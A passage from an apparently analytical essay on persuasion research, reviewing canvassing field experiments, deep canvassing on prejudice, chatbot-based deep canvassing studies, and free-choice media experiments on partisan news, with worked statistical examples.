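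In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman report that this kind of targeting gained an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. The 5.6 is the gain over targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, not the effect of an average conversation. The brief gives no margin of error for either number.

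Kalla and Broockman are more cautious in the underlying article. To check whether the new targeting worked, they compared changes in opinion among voters whom Working America had canvassed with changes among voters it had not. This method is weaker than random assignment because the two groups' opinions might have diverged even without canvassing. Of the four estimates for presidential and Senate candidates in Ohio and North Carolina, only the one for the presidential race in Ohio was statistically significant, at about 2.8 points.

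In an article for the political science site Good Authority, they add that Working America stopped talking to voters who reacted negatively. A campaign can raise its average effect this way without getting any better at persuading resistant people. A chatbot that learned to seek out receptive users could do the same, and its results would then poorly predict its effect on everyone else.

### Explanations for the near-zero effect

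Refusal alone can't explain the result, because the canvassing experiments compare only people who came to the door. Some of the earlier experiments used vote counts instead of surveys, assigning whole precincts to receive a campaign's messages. In general elections, the average effect in these precinct experiments was −0.02 points.

The canvassing studies also don't show what happens when someone argues at length with committed opponents. Working America had chosen voters it thought it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that 70% of the voters its canvassers reached in the North Carolina experiment had voted for Barack Obama in 2012, and only 13% for Mitt Romney. Many presumably supported Hillary Clinton already and could not move much further toward her. Under the script, a canvasser who met a Trump supporter was to say that Working America considered Clinton the best candidate,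 hand over a leaflet and end the conversation.

The Ohio script did call for arguing with Trump supporters, and the Ohio sample was more evenly divided between the parties. The effect on presidential choice was still about zero. The null result is therefore unlikely to come only from trying to persuade people who already agreed, but the Ohio evidence is one experiment with a few hundred people.

Party loyalty probably accounts for part of the result. In North Carolina, canvassers spoke with voters about the presidential and Senate races and, on the same visits, left flyers about the races for governor and the state Supreme Court. Only the Supreme Court race was nonpartisan. The visits moved support for the endorsed judge by about 9 points but did not significantly change support in any of the three partisan races.

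But most voters also know much less about a judge than about Clinton or Trump, so the comparison can't separate loyalty from prior knowledge. Some people may also have had the flyer in view when they answered the survey. Party labels were already present in August, when canvassing still moved votes in the Ohio Senate race, so for loyalty to be the explanation, it would have to grow stronger, or become easier to act on, as the election approached.

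Rival messages are one possible reason for that change. An opponent's ads reach the treated and placebo groups alike, so they don't bias the comparison, but they may leave a canvasser with little to add. On its simplest version, this explanation says that voters have heard so much from campaigns that one more contact makes no difference. Two findings count against it:

- Kalla and Broockman also find minimal effects in uncompetitive general elections, where voters hear less from campaigns.
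- In a large Oregon experiment on ballot measures, mail moved votes on the contested measures by 1.6 to 2.8 points, while the two uncontested measures hardly moved.

Persuasion can therefore work even when campaigns oppose each other. The Oregon comparison is imperfect because the uncontested measures passed or failed by more than 40 points, so there may have been few people left to persuade. Campaigns also competed less at the door than in the media. In an election-day survey, 24% of voters whom Working America had not canvassed recalled in-person contact from a campaign, and 92% recalled television ads.

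Voters' existing knowledge seems to explain more of the exceptions. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, people have learned most of what they care to retain, and that this information usually favors the party they already support. The Oregon letters about abortion worked on voters who held a specific false belief and would have wanted to know the truth. Early canvassing and flyers about an obscure judge were also more likely to tell people something new. But no experiment in the collection varied knowledge while holding party labels and timing fixed, so this remains an interpretation of the pattern.

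An AI chatbot can keep supplying new information for as long as someone is willing to talk. Whether that helps persuade a voter depends on why they haven't changed their mind. A voter who lacks a relevant fact may respond to a better-informed persuader, but one who knows the facts and wants their party to win may not.

Poor canvassing is a less convincing explanation. Working America's canvassing was effective in the Philadelphia primary, and in North Carolina a separate program of visits raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points, an effect 43% larger than earlier research would predict. Working America's persuasive visits may still have been too slight to have a lasting effect. Only 38% of the voters it had canvassed recalled any in-person contact from a campaign when surveyed on election day.

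Better methods might therefore persuade more voters. In Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman note that early experiments on turnout were also discouraging. Conventional efforts to get people to vote raise turnout by about 0.2 percentage points on average, but those that draw on psychological research raise it by about 2. Kalla and Broockman expect that new approaches to persuasion could produce a similar improvement. Researchers have since tested one such approach, long conversations about prejudice, in detail.

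### Statistical power, television and later evidence

A stronger objection is that the evidence does not establish that the effect is zero. Most of the experiments could not detect an effect of 1 or 2 points. In the Ohio experiment, the estimated effect on presidential choice on election day was −0.03 points, but the interval ran from about −4 to 4. Pooling the experiments narrows the range but does not rule out effects that would matter in a close race. The upper end of the interval for personal contact, 1.66 points, would mean one vote for every 60 conversations. That many conversations would be expensive with paid canvassers but might not be with a chatbot.

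The experiments also measure the effect of one additional contact, not of a whole campaign. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up, and they suggest testing this by randomly assigning entire campaign strategies to districts. But unpublished experiments probably didn't find large effects. When Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers for unpublished work, they learned of at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up.

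Television is the largest gap in their evidence. Campaigns spend much of their money on it, but the pooled estimate for the last two months of general elections includes only two television studies. One found an effect of −0.39 points and the other 1.22, and both confidence intervals easily include zero.

A later and much larger collection of campaign experiments addresses a different question. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, an ad-testing platform. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had the complete archive, so their sample was not limited to successes that campaigns chose to share.

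*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* reports that the ads had an average effect on vote choice of 1.51 points in 2020 races below the presidency. This effect comes from forced exposure, and people at home could leave the room or forget the ad by election day, so it doesn't overturn the field experiments. The archive is better evidence that ads can persuade people who watch them than that campaigns change election results.

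It also shows why experienced campaigners find it hard to choose a good message. After Hewitt and colleagues allowed for chance, the effects of different ads on vote choice had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the down-ballot 2020 races and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive explained at most 39% of the variation in these effects, and none in one set of races. Campaigns therefore learn more by testing ads than by relying on theory, much as Working America learned more about its voters by canvassing some of them first. Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that most of the benefit goes to campaigns with enough money to show their best ads widely.

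## Deep canvassing on prejudice and immigration

Deep canvassers go door to door and try to persuade voters in conversations of about ten minutes. They ask about the voter's views, listen without judgment and exchange personal stories. In field experiments, these conversations have reduced prejudice against transgender people and unauthorized immigrants for months, whereas ordinary campaign visits rarely have lasting effects on how people vote. Because canvassers arrive uninvited, they meet some people who would never have sought such a conversation.

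### How the conversation works

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested deep canvassing about immigration. At the door, the canvasser asks what the voter thinks of a policy on immigrants and what considerations the voter sees on each side. The canvasser doesn't criticize the answers, even hostile ones.

The canvasser then tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants. Next, the canvasser asks the voter to describe a time when they really needed compassion and someone showed it to them. The canvasser wants the voter to notice a parallel with the situation of immigrants and say so aloud. The canvasser waits until after this exchange to correct common misconceptions and explain why they support the policy. At the end, the canvasser asks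 whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

The canvassers developed the question about compassion by testing prompts for about six weeks on voters outside the study. They dropped a prompt about a time when the voter had shown compassion to somebody else because it produced less understanding of what immigrants go through.

Kalla and Broockman see deep canvassing as a way around motivated reasoning. On their account, people resist persuasion because changing their mind would mean admitting a mistake, might put them at odds with their party, and can feel like giving in to manipulation. People can also counter an argument. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but it is harder to rebut a story about one person. A canvasser who listens without judging should also give the voter less to defend against.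 In this theory, both the stories and the listening help persuade, and the early experiments tested them together.

### The Miami experiment

In December 2014, Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people in housing, employment and public accommodations. Two LGBT organizations feared a backlash and sent canvassers to talk to voters. According to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, the canvassers worked in neighborhoods that had supported an earlier anti-LGBT ballot initiative.

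Broockman and Kalla measured the results of deep canvassing in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They had earlier tried to repeat a 2014 study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green on conversations about same-sex marriage, and exposed problems that led the journal *Science* to retract it (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

The researchers randomly assigned households either to a conversation about transgender people or to a placebo conversation about recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, showed voters a video with arguments on both sides and asked about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different. Follow-up surveys began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The surveys looked like a general university study, with dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone connected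 the surveys with the canvassers. Participants therefore had little reason to give answers that would please a canvasser. Answers meant to please are harder to rule out when a survey asks for opinions straight after a chat with a bot.

The conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer, a survey scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treated group was still more accepting three months later.

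The results for the anti-discrimination law are less clear. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so from the six-week survey onward they defined the word in the question. They registered this reasoning before running that survey. With the definition included, treated voters supported the law more than the placebo group did, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

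In the same survey, everyone then watched one of three ads from campaigns against similar laws elsewhere. Support fell in both groups but stayed 0.40 points higher in the treated group. By three months the effect of the ads had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points. Broockman and Kalla tested these two gaps with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, both would narrowly miss statistical significance. The evidence that the conversations reduced prejudice is much stronger than the evidence that the change in policy views survives an opposing campaign.

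### From 68,378 letters to 501 open doors

The Miami experiment began with a letter inviting registered voters to an online survey. The table tracks these voters from that point, with the treatment and placebo groups combined.

| Stage | Voters | Share of previous stage | Share of all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation by mail | 68,378 | – | 100% |
| Completed the first survey | 1,825 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
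| Came to the door | 501 | 27.5% | 0.73% |
| Answered the three-month survey | 385 | 76.8% | 0.56% |

By far the biggest loss came from people who ignored a survey letter that had no visible connection with canvassing, so this does not mean that 99% of voters refused to talk. Some of those people would surely have opened the door. The 1,324 people who took the survey but never came to the door may have been avoiding strangers, or they may have been at work.

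Still, the experiment does not show how any of these people would have responded. Attrition was similar in the later immigration experiment. Of 217,600 voters invited, 7,870 (3.6%) took the first survey and 2,374 (1.1%) came to the door.

### Conversations with and without stories

In the immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman tested whether the stories matter. Local organizations canvassed in central Tennessee, Fresno and Orange County between August and October 2018, in areas where they expected more hostility to unauthorized immigrants. Some voters got the full conversation. Others got an abbreviated version without the exchange of stories, in which the canvasser still asked for the voter's view, corrected misconceptions and argued for the policy. A third group got a one-minute placebo conversation.

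Two further experiments concerned prejudice against transgender people. In one, canvassers in four cities either showed a video and exchanged stories or showed only the video. In the video, a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's restroom and other customers stepped in. In the other experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 is 2 points. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

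| Conversation | Average effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who began the conversation | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami: stories and video | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigration: stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3–6 months |
| Immigration: arguments only | 0.02† | 0.03† | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people: stories and video | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people: video only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
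| Transgender people: stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The arguments had no detectable effect without the stories. The difference between the full and abbreviated conversations was statistically significant when averaged over all the surveys, but not in every survey. The full conversation also averaged 11 minutes and the abbreviated one 5, so the extra time could have mattered. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in the experiment with the video, where the two versions lasted about 10.5 and 7.7 minutes. They also point out that filling the extra time with more arguments would have changed the content in another way.

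Arguments failed at the door, even though they regularly moved people on both sides in the survey experiments. Timing may partly explain the difference. Survey experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, but the first survey here began four days after the visit, so it would have missed any effect that faded before then.

The full immigration conversation raised the average share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by 2.2 points, just short of statistical significance. So there is better evidence that the conversation made lukewarm supporters firmer than that it turned opponents into supporters, although neither figure would reflect a shift from strong to mild opposition.

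These effects are small compared with the 14 points by which AI conversations moved British policy views, but they were measured much later. Kalla and Broockman's effect on policy views at three to six months was 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 points if the standard deviation is 25. Roughly 2 points of the British effect remained after five to ten months. The issues and participants were too different for a close comparison, but the gap between canvassers and chatbots looks far smaller after several months.

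The immigration canvass also had an effect during a hostile campaign, when Donald Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. In the two later experiments on prejudice against transgender people, the results were much the same on questions asked after participants had watched an opposing ad, which supports the weaker finding from Miami.

### People who open the door and then leave

Kalla and Broockman call the first results column in the table an intention-to-treat effect, but it covers only people who came to the door or answered the phone. A campaign would want the average effect over everyone on its list. In the immigration experiment, canvassers reached about 30% of the people they were looking for. Assuming no effect on the people they didn't reach, the average over the whole list would be about 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 standard deviations.

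Some of those who opened the door did not want the conversation either. About 70% of the voters reached for the full immigration conversation stayed to the end. By phone, the effect on people who got as far as giving their opinion of the policy was twice the average effect on everyone who picked up, which implies that only about half got that far. The people who left early are the closest the experiments come to observing avoiders. They count toward the average effect on everyone reached, so their leaving makes that average smaller but doesn't bias it. The estimate for people who gave an opinion also assumes that a canvasser has no effect on someone who leaves before giving one.

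### Republicans and people with hostile views

The Miami conversations had significant effects on registered Democrats and Republicans, and on people who began either more or less accepting than average. In the immigration experiment, Kalla and Broockman found significant effects among Republicans and independents, and few clear differences between groups of any kind. Results in the two later experiments on prejudice against transgender people were also consistent across parties.

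This is good evidence that opponents can change their minds and hold their new views for months. It is weaker evidence that they change as much as everyone else, since an effect can be significant in two groups and still be much larger in one. Miami participants who were less accepting than average were also not necessarily hostile. As in the survey experiments, the researchers didn't measure people's motives, so the results can't show that stories overcome motivated reasoning in particular.

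The method's effect may also depend on the issue. Broockman and Kalla caution that attitudes toward transgender people may be less entrenched than attitudes toward other groups, and many voters in Miami seem not to have known the word "transgender". Unauthorized immigration was a harder test because nearly everyone had already heard the arguments. An early trial of long doorstep conversations about abortion found no effect on attitudes.

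### Testing listening on its own

Many organizers regard nonjudgmental listening as central to deep canvassing, but training canvassers to do it takes time. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of listening separately from that of storytelling. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practiced high-quality, nonjudgmental listening, so participants got both, one, or neither.

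The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effect was still there five weeks later. When the canvasser listened especially well, participants thought better of the canvasser and processed the conversation more thoroughly, but the story was no more persuasive. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, says in BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) that this finding challenges a basic assumption about dialogue between people who disagree.

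Listening to voters may still help them receive the message, in Zaller's terms, even if it doesn't help them accept it. A canvasser who starts by asking for a voter's opinion may keep some people talking who would have closed the door if lectured. This experiment would miss that benefit because its participants had already agreed to a video conversation.

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also suggests that the content of the stories matters. It distinguishes several uses of stories that earlier experiments had combined, and its evidence favors hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. This fits the result for the video, which worked even though voters didn't know the woman in it or tell a story of their own.

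This suits a chatbot, which can tell a story about somebody else even though it has no life story of its own to share and people may not see it as a sympathetic listener.

### Chatbots that canvass

Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, built a chatbot for deep canvassing on social media. They based its scripts on those that transgender allies had used in the original canvassing study. The chatbot detected the topic of a user's message and sent a relevant prewritten reply, such as information or a story about a third person. It also encouraged the user to take a transgender person's perspective.

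According to UChicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*, the study ran on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses. Offer-Westort recruits participants for such studies directly from social media, so they are closer to an ordinary online audience than a survey panel would be. But the 5,000 figure counts only completed surveys, so it doesn't show what share of the people approached took part.

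The conversations improved attitudes toward transgender people and related policies compared with a control condition, even though participants knew they were talking to a bot. Offer-Westort and colleagues found positive and significant estimates after adjusting for participants' characteristics and reweighting the sample. However, different numbers or kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, and when the researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the results, the range of possible effects included zero.

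A made-up example shows how such a range arises. Suppose 100 people are assigned to talk to the chatbot and 100 to a control group. In the chatbot group, 70 people finish the study, and 49 of them support an anti-discrimination law. In the control group, 90 finish, and 54 of them support it. Among those who finished, support is 70% with the chatbot and 60% without, a gain of 10 points. But if all 30 dropouts from the chatbot group oppose the law and all 10 from the control group support it, the true figures are 49% and 64%, and the chatbot group is 15 points behind. If the dropouts hold the opposite views, it is 25 points ahead. The true effect is probably far from both extremes, but the data alone can't rule them out.

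Automation can make commercial sense even if a chatbot is less persuasive than a human. If a doorstep conversation cost $50 and a chatbot conversation $1, a chatbot with a tenth of the effect would still produce five times as much change per dollar. But the range for this chatbot's effect includes zero, so it may not have achieved even a tenth of what the canvassers did.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues assigned 1,108 Americans to discuss either immigration or smartphones with a language model. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0–100 scale.

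These AI effects are close to the 0.12 that Kalla and Broockman found among voters who began the immigration conversation at the door. But the canvassers' result is more impressive because it was measured over several months, while the AI's effects were measured immediately.

Costello and colleagues also analyzed the transcripts and found that the best predictor of attitude change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a story about a particular immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. These findings match the experiments with canvassers, but they are only correlations. People who say they have no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade whatever they hear next.

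A chatbot that relied on moral appeals had less durable effects. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for transgender rights by appealing to the moral values, such as fairness or loyalty, that each participant had ranked highest in a questionnaire. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later. This might be because the chatbot and participants did not exchange stories, but the study also differed from the immigration study in topic, participants and conversation length.

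In Crabtree and colleagues' study, 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group, who had no conversation. A placebo conversation like the one about smartphones would probably have made the dropout rates more similar. If the extra 10.7% who left had started out one standard deviation less supportive than average, their absence alone would raise the chatbot group's average by about 0.12 standard deviations, more than the smallest reported effect.

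Crabtree and colleagues had measured participants' attitudes beforehand, so they could correct for differences of this kind, and their results held.

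## Media experiments that compare people who would watch with people who would not

In the deep canvassing experiments, avoiders appear mainly as people who never came to the door or who left early. Researchers who study partisan news can learn about avoiders more directly by letting some participants choose what to read or watch, assigning content to the rest, and comparing the results. This gives separate estimates of a message's effect on avoiders and on choosers, the people who would pick the message if given the choice.

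### The free-choice design

Gaines and Kuklinski proposed dividing participants at random into a treatment group that gets the message, a control group that gets something else, and a choice group whose members pick between the two. Each group should contain about the same share of choosers, but choosers and avoiders see different things depending on the group:

| Group | What choosers see | What avoiders see |
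|---|---|---|
| Control | The alternative | The alternative |
| Choice | The message | The alternative |
| Treatment | The message | The message |

Let *a* be the share of the choice group who pick the message. Only choosers have a different experience in the choice group than in the control group. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore the effect on choosers multiplied by *a*, and dividing by *a* recovers the effect itself:

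effect on choosers = (mean of choice group − mean of control group) / *a*

Only avoiders have a different experience in the treatment group than in the choice group, and they make up 1 − *a* of each, so

effect on avoiders = (mean of treatment group − mean of choice group) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose support for a policy averages 50 points in the control group, 56 in the treatment group and 52.4 in the choice group, where 30% pick the message. The effect on choosers is (52.4 − 50) / 0.3 = 8 points, and the effect on avoiders is (56 − 52.4) / 0.7, or about 5.1 points. Researchers can calculate both effects without identifying which people in the treatment and control groups are avoiders. If they had no choice group, they would know only that the average effect was 6 points.

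### Resentment and statistical noise

The calculation assumes that having no choice doesn't change people's answers. Suppose that people resent having no choice and rate the policy 1 point lower, whatever they read. The control average falls to 49 and the treatment average to 55. An ordinary experiment would still show a 6-point effect, because both averages fall by the same amount. But the estimated effect on choosers rises from 8 points to 11.3, and the estimated effect on avoiders falls from 5.1 to 3.7.

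Avoiders might also resent the message in particular. That resentment is a real effect of being made to read it, but they might react differently if they came across the message by accident in a social media feed.

The estimates are also noisy, because dividing by a small share magnifies chance differences between the groups. Srinivasan works out how noisy they are when half the participants are in the choice group and a quarter in each of the others:

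standard error = 2.45 × standard deviation of answers / (share × √number of participants)

Here "share" means *a* for choosers and 1 − *a* for avoiders. With 1,000 participants, a standard deviation of 25 points and 30% choosers, the standard error is about 6.5 points for choosers and 2.8 for avoiders, so the 8-point effect on choosers in the example would not be statistically significant.

In Gaines and Kuklinski's own study of attack ads, the estimated effect on Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama was −9.5 points among those who would choose to watch and −3.4 among those who would not, according to *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a guide to software for the calculation. The standard errors were 13.1 and 7.1, so the study can't show whether the ads affected either group, let alone which group they affected more.

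### Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network

The two formulas work when participants choose between one message and one alternative. Studies of partisan news usually need at least three options, because one person may skip a Fox News story to read one from the liberal network MSNBC, while another may skip it to read a recipe. Both avoid Fox, but they may respond to it very differently, and the group averages can't separate their responses.

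The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used two approaches to this problem. In one, they assigned half their participants to liberal news, conservative news or entertainment, and let the other half choose. In the other, they asked participants what they would prefer to watch, then randomly assigned what they watched. The second approach estimates the effect on each audience, but only if people would choose what they say they would.

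A 2019 experiment by de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined the two. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network, then gave them unrelated questions and tasks. After that, half the participants chose an article and half got one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalizing marijuana and MSNBC's supported it. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping.

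The main outcome was an index of ten questions about marijuana and drugs, which can be read as a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Among people who preferred the Food Network, those who read Fox ended up about 4 points more conservative than those who read MSNBC. The difference was 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox and a statistically insignificant 1.8 points among people who preferred MSNBC.

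The people who would have avoided political news moved the most, but only half a point more than Fox's own audience. This suggests that avoiders are not much harder to persuade, at least on an issue like marijuana that divides politicians within both parties, but the gap is too small to show that they are easier to persuade. The researchers chose marijuana partly because of that division and acknowledge that the choice may have limited motivated reasoning. They found largely similar patterns on fracking, charter schools and military strikes against the Islamic State.

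The results also suggest that opposing news can narrow disagreements. When participants chose their own article, Fox readers were 16 points more conservative than MSNBC readers. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that the gap would shrink to about 10 points if each audience read the other's article.

All these estimates rely on what people said they would read. In the half of the sample that could choose, 16 to 19% of each audience picked a different article from the one they had named. If these people respond unusually, the estimates are inaccurate. The researchers calculated that the 4-point effect could be zero if the average opinions of people who say they prefer entertainment and people who choose it differed by as little as 2 points. After they allowed for sampling error, a 1-point difference was enough.

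### People who prefer entertainment and people who avoid the other side

Researchers can check what people say against their browsing records. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with 3,513 Americans from a commercial panel, nearly all of whom let the company track which websites they visited. The team could sort participants by how much news they actually read and how partisan it was.

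People who preferred entertainment were open to persuasion from both Fox and MSNBC, whether the researchers measured preference by survey answers or by browsing. For people who preferred partisan news, the results depended on the measure. Those who said they preferred one side's network seemed open to the other's, but those whose browsing was strongly partisan changed their attitudes little, and mostly in response to their own side.

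This fits the account based on Zaller's model, in which people who avoid a message out of indifference are easier to persuade than people who don't want to hear it. A persuader who wants to reach committed opponents therefore can't infer much from how people respond when they would merely prefer to read something else, such as recipes.

Browsing records miss television and print, and researchers have to estimate each website's political slant. Still, the records suggest that asking people in a survey which news sources they prefer can make strong partisans look more persuadable than they are.

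### What remains after a week

Avoiders and choosers may also differ in how long they stay persuaded. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed people news from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network in three experiments and surveyed them again over the following weeks. In the first experiment, on marijuana, the Fox article made attitudes more conservative by just over 0.1 standard deviations initially and by about 0.2 in the final survey. The MSNBC article had no clear effect.

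The other two experiments were about breaking up big technology companies. Participants chose which of nine companies they wanted the government to break up. Immediately after watching an MSNBC clip in favor of breakups, people picked an average of 0.49 more companies than those who had watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. In the experiment with written articles, Fox's arguments against breakups had an immediate effect, but it was close to zero a week later.

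Effects seemed to last longer among people who preferred partisan news than among those who preferred entertainment. The estimates for these groups are imprecise, and only 38% and 54% of participants returned for the second survey in the two technology experiments. But if the pattern is real, people who normally avoid political news may be easy to persuade but quick to return to their earlier views. A survey taken straight after the message would then exaggerate how persuadable they are.

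Baum and colleagues also tested whether a second article adds to the effect of the first, which matters for any source that people return to often. Their estimates were too noisy to tell. They calculated that even a simplified experiment, comparing one Fox article with two, would need more than 11,000 people if the second article had as large an effect as the first, and more if its effect was smaller.

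### How the alternative changes the answer

Whether avoiders seem more or less persuadable than choosers can depend on what else researchers offer them to watch. Srinivasan gives the example of a right-leaning program that Republicans are eager to watch, moderates might watch and Democrats would refuse to watch. The program persuades only moderates, because Republicans already agree with it and Democrats distrust it.

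The same program can appear to persuade only the people who choose it or only the people who avoid it, depending on the alternative. Suppose the three groups are equally large, and the program moves moderates by 9 points and the other two groups not at all. If the alternative is dull, Republicans and moderates choose the program, so the effect is 4.5 points among choosers and zero among avoiders. If the alternative is fun, moderates choose it and only Republicans choose the program, so the effect is zero among choosers and 4.5 points among avoiders.

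The partisan news experiments are vulnerable to this problem. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered a single entertainment option, articles about grocery shopping, and 30% of participants with a free choice took it. When they tried offering several kinds, such a large majority chose entertainment that the full study would have been too expensive. Many people whom the researchers counted as an audience for partisan news would therefore avoid it if they had as many alternatives as they do on their phones.

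Srinivasan measures willingness by the payment people ask for to watch an ad, which doesn't depend on the alternative. In an experiment on gun control, participants named their price and then watched an ad from the National Rifle Association, an ad from the gun-safety group Sandy Hook Promise, or a message about texting while driving. The table shows the effects of the two gun ads, with standard errors in parentheses. Support for gun control is on a seven-point scale, and priority is the rank people gave gun laws among five issues.

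| Willingness to watch an ad | NRA ad: support for gun control | Sandy Hook Promise ad: priority of gun laws |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.39 (0.19) | +0.33 (0.16) |
| Medium | −0.39 (0.24) | +0.13 (0.19) |
| Low | −0.34 (0.22) | 0.00 (0.19) |

The NRA ad had about the same effect whether or not people wanted to watch, while the Sandy Hook Promise ad seemed to raise the issue's priority only among willing viewers. Srinivasan emphasizes the second result, but the difference between the most and least willing viewers is 0.33 ranks with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be chance.

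Participants also named a price for watching an advertisement in general, not specifically one about guns. Someone who finds all ads tedious would have named a high price, and a gun control supporter who hates the NRA might have named a low one. The liberals who were least willing to watch are the closest this experiment has to people who both oppose the message and avoid it. Among them, the NRA ad reduced support for gun control by 0.16 points, compared with 0.40 among the most willing liberals. Both standard errors are above 0.2, so the estimates are too imprecise to show whether reluctant opponents respond less.

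### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

These experiments exposed people to only one article or ad, and the participants had not necessarily been avoiding its source. Broockman and Kalla tested much greater exposure on people who had been avoiding the source. They recruited registered voters who regularly watched Fox News and watched CNN for less than 30 minutes a month. According to CJR (2022), these viewers reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans.

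In September 2020, during the presidential campaign, the researchers offered a random group of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for a month, and quizzed them on what they had seen. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports a sample of 763, with 304 in the paid group. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, which comes to about 25 hours over the month and $87 a week per person.

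The published article, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, reports that the paid viewers learned about events from CNN's coverage and that their political attitudes became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla attribute some of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that this means networks choose which information to report according to whether it helps their side. A loyal Fox viewer may therefore hold a view partly because he has never heard the facts against it, and he can learn them without abandoning his party.

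Most of the paid viewers went back to their old habits when the money stopped, and the effects largely faded. CNN persuaded people while they were watching, unlike late contact in general elections, but they didn't want to keep watching. PolitiFact reports that Broockman told an audience that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers don't want alternatives.

The results seem to conflict with the browsing study, in which people with strongly partisan news habits barely responded to the other side. The amount of exposure may explain the difference, since 25 hours of television can supply many more facts than one article. The quizzes also gave viewers a reason to pay attention. But viewers were free to keep watching Fox. Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying that they never explicitly told the paid group to stop, so the experiment may understate the effect of a complete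 switch.

### What payment can show about avoiders

Paying people to watch brings some avoiders into a study, so researchers can measure how they respond once they see a message. The CNN experiment is good evidence that people can avoid a source for years and still learn from it. It provides no evidence about viewers who would have refused $15 an hour or people who would never have joined a study. They may have stronger reasons for avoiding CNN than those who accepted the payment.

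Researchers could learn more by varying how much they pay people to watch. Suppose that 20% of people accept a low payment and the message moves them by 4 points on average, while 40% accept a high payment and it moves them by 3. The average effect across everyone offered a payment is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points for the low payment and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points for the high one. The extra 0.4 points come from the additional 20% who watch only for the high payment, so the average effect on them is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points. If the effect keeps shrinking as the payment rises, the remaining 60% are probably even harder to persuade, though researchers can't confirm this from the data. This calculation also assumes that a larger payment doesn't make people more attentive or more eager to please.

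An experiment that pays people to watch doesn't show how many would watch without pay. For a persuader who can't pay, the viewers' return to Fox is probably a better guide than their response to CNN.

### Applying the free-choice design to a chatbot

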